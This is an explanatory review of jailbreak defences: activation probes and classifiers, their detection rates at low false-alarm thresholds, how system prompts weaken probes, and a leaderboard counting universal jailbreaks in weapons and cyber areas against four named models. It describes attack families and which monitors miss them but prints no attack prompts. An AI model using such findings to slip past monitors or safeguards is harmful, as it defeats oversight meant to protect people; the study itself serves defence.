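The share of jailbreaks detected depends on the combination of attack and model, and the distinction between suffixes and fluent text does not explain the variation. MTK caught most PAIR prompts on every model, so rewritten requests do not always escape activation monitors. It did worse on persuasive paraphrases, although those samples were small (44 prompts from GPT-4 and 37 from Llama 2).

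A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks at a particular threshold. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.94 for SAA but caught only 11% of SAA prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. It caught all of them at 7.6%, so most SAA prompts scored higher than most harmless prompts but just below the threshold for the 5.4% rate.

At a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, which Tehabsim and colleagues consider more realistic for deployment, none of the internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, a detector with exactly those rates would flag about 42 jailbreaks and 999 harmless prompts out of every 100,000, so only about one alarm in 25 would be real.

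The detector that reached 41.6%, on Llama 3, was a linear probe trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts, so it could catch jailbreaks only where they shared features with plain harmful requests. Across the four models, it caught between 19% and 42% of attacks at the 1% setting and between 40% and 71% at the 5% setting. Many jailbreaks therefore share a trace with ordinary harmful requests, but it is often too weak to stand out from the variation among harmless prompts.

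Tehabsim and colleagues then changed MTK's reference bank to test whether MTK could learn a missing family. On Llama 3, replacing 200 of the 800 harmful examples with prompts shaped like SAA raised detection of SAA from 0.2% to 100% but lowered average detection of the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. If all the attacks left the same trace, examples of one should have improved detection of the others, or at least not lowered it. The drop might instead come from how MTK ranks examples, since the new ones also change the scores of harmless prompts and therefore the threshold.

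The evaluation used only published attack prompts, none of which had been adapted to the detectors. Its figures include prompts the model would have refused anyway, so they measure how often a detector flags attacks, not how much harm it prevents.

Ordinary differences in deployment can also weaken a detector. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the attack prompts fixed and changed only the system prompt, for example by giving the model a conscientious personality. One attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%.

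Researchers trained a probe on Llama-2-13B's activations just before the answer to find a refusal-related direction that separates successful attacks from failed ones. The probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.976 under the personality system prompts used to train it, but 0.890 under role system prompts that users had shared online. When trained on the role prompts, it reached 0.943 on them. The experiment used only one attack, so the drop comes from the system prompts alone. A direction computed under one system prompt may therefore detect attacks less accurately in another application, even when the attack was in its training data.

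### Checking the content of requests and answers

A safeguard can also check the content of the request, the answer or both. A classifier that checks only the answer does not depend on why the model complied. If the answer contains instructions for making a weapon, the classifier should block them whether the jailbreak used a suffix, a persuasive story or a cipher. If a rewrite has made the request milder, the answer may be milder too, and letting it through may be correct.

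Classifiers that read only the request face some of the same difficulties as the model. Llama Guard 3 missed most of the persuasive prompts that Zhao and colleagues used to test their guard. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared MTK with alternatives, the best of which was SelfDefend, which uses a separate language model to judge the prompt. SelfDefend's average AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.86 on every target model, while HiddenDetect's, based on similarity to a refusal direction, ranged from 0.58 to 0.90. SelfDefend's results are steadier because its judge does not read the target's activations.

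With its threshold set for 5% false alarms on ordinary prompts, SelfDefend caught 99% of GCG prompts but also flagged 55% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Adding examples of such harmless prompts to its training data reduced that share to 26%. MTK flagged 2%, helped by 200 similar prompts in its reference bank. A detector that judges content doesn't need jailbreaks to share a trace, but it still has to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones that only mention danger.

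Commercial developers combine several safeguards. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, that Anthropic deployed its Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and that OpenAI deployed several layers of defence with ChatGPT Agent two months later. They recommend filters on both requests and answers that can read common encodings and consider the whole conversation. Because disguised text can get past such filters, they also recommend monitoring the model's reasoning, which may reveal compliance even when the final answer is encoded.

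They also recommend classifiers that read activations while the model is answering, citing *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). These classifiers look for harmful content as the model produces it rather than for the trace of an attack, so they don't depend on different jailbreaks sharing a mechanism. They do require the model to represent the harm in its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that the harm signal grows clearer as a harmful answer continues, which suggests that open models often represent it.

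None of these layers is enough alone. In tests by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, for example, Boundary Point Jailbreaking got almost every prompt past Anthropic's classifiers.

### How unevenly deployed models resist jailbreaks

Timm and colleagues tested the flagship models of four companies in July 2026. They assembled 67 techniques, such as role play, encodings and fabricated examples of compliance, most adapted from public sources and a few their own. They combined these into 1,000 random jailbreaks and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. The requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it obtained specific, usable help on at least 75% of the 72 requests in an area.

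| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-chosen | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, while none worked against the models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for either of those two by random search, if one exists, would cost more than $14,200 per subject. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. None of the expert's combinations was universal for biology against Grok 4.5 either, although ten were against its predecessor, Grok 4.3.

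The automated judges missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that people identified in a validation sample, so the true counts for Grok and Gemini may be higher. All four companies have since released newer models.

The leaderboard excludes attacks that adapt to the target's responses or use its gradients, which rules out PAIR and GCG. A model with no universal jailbreaks in this test could still be vulnerable to such attacks. Timm and colleagues tested the models through the companies' public interfaces, so either the model itself or a separate filter could have blocked a request. They attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. That explanation fits the two companies' histories, but a comparison of four companies cannot separate the effect of the filters from that of better refusal training.
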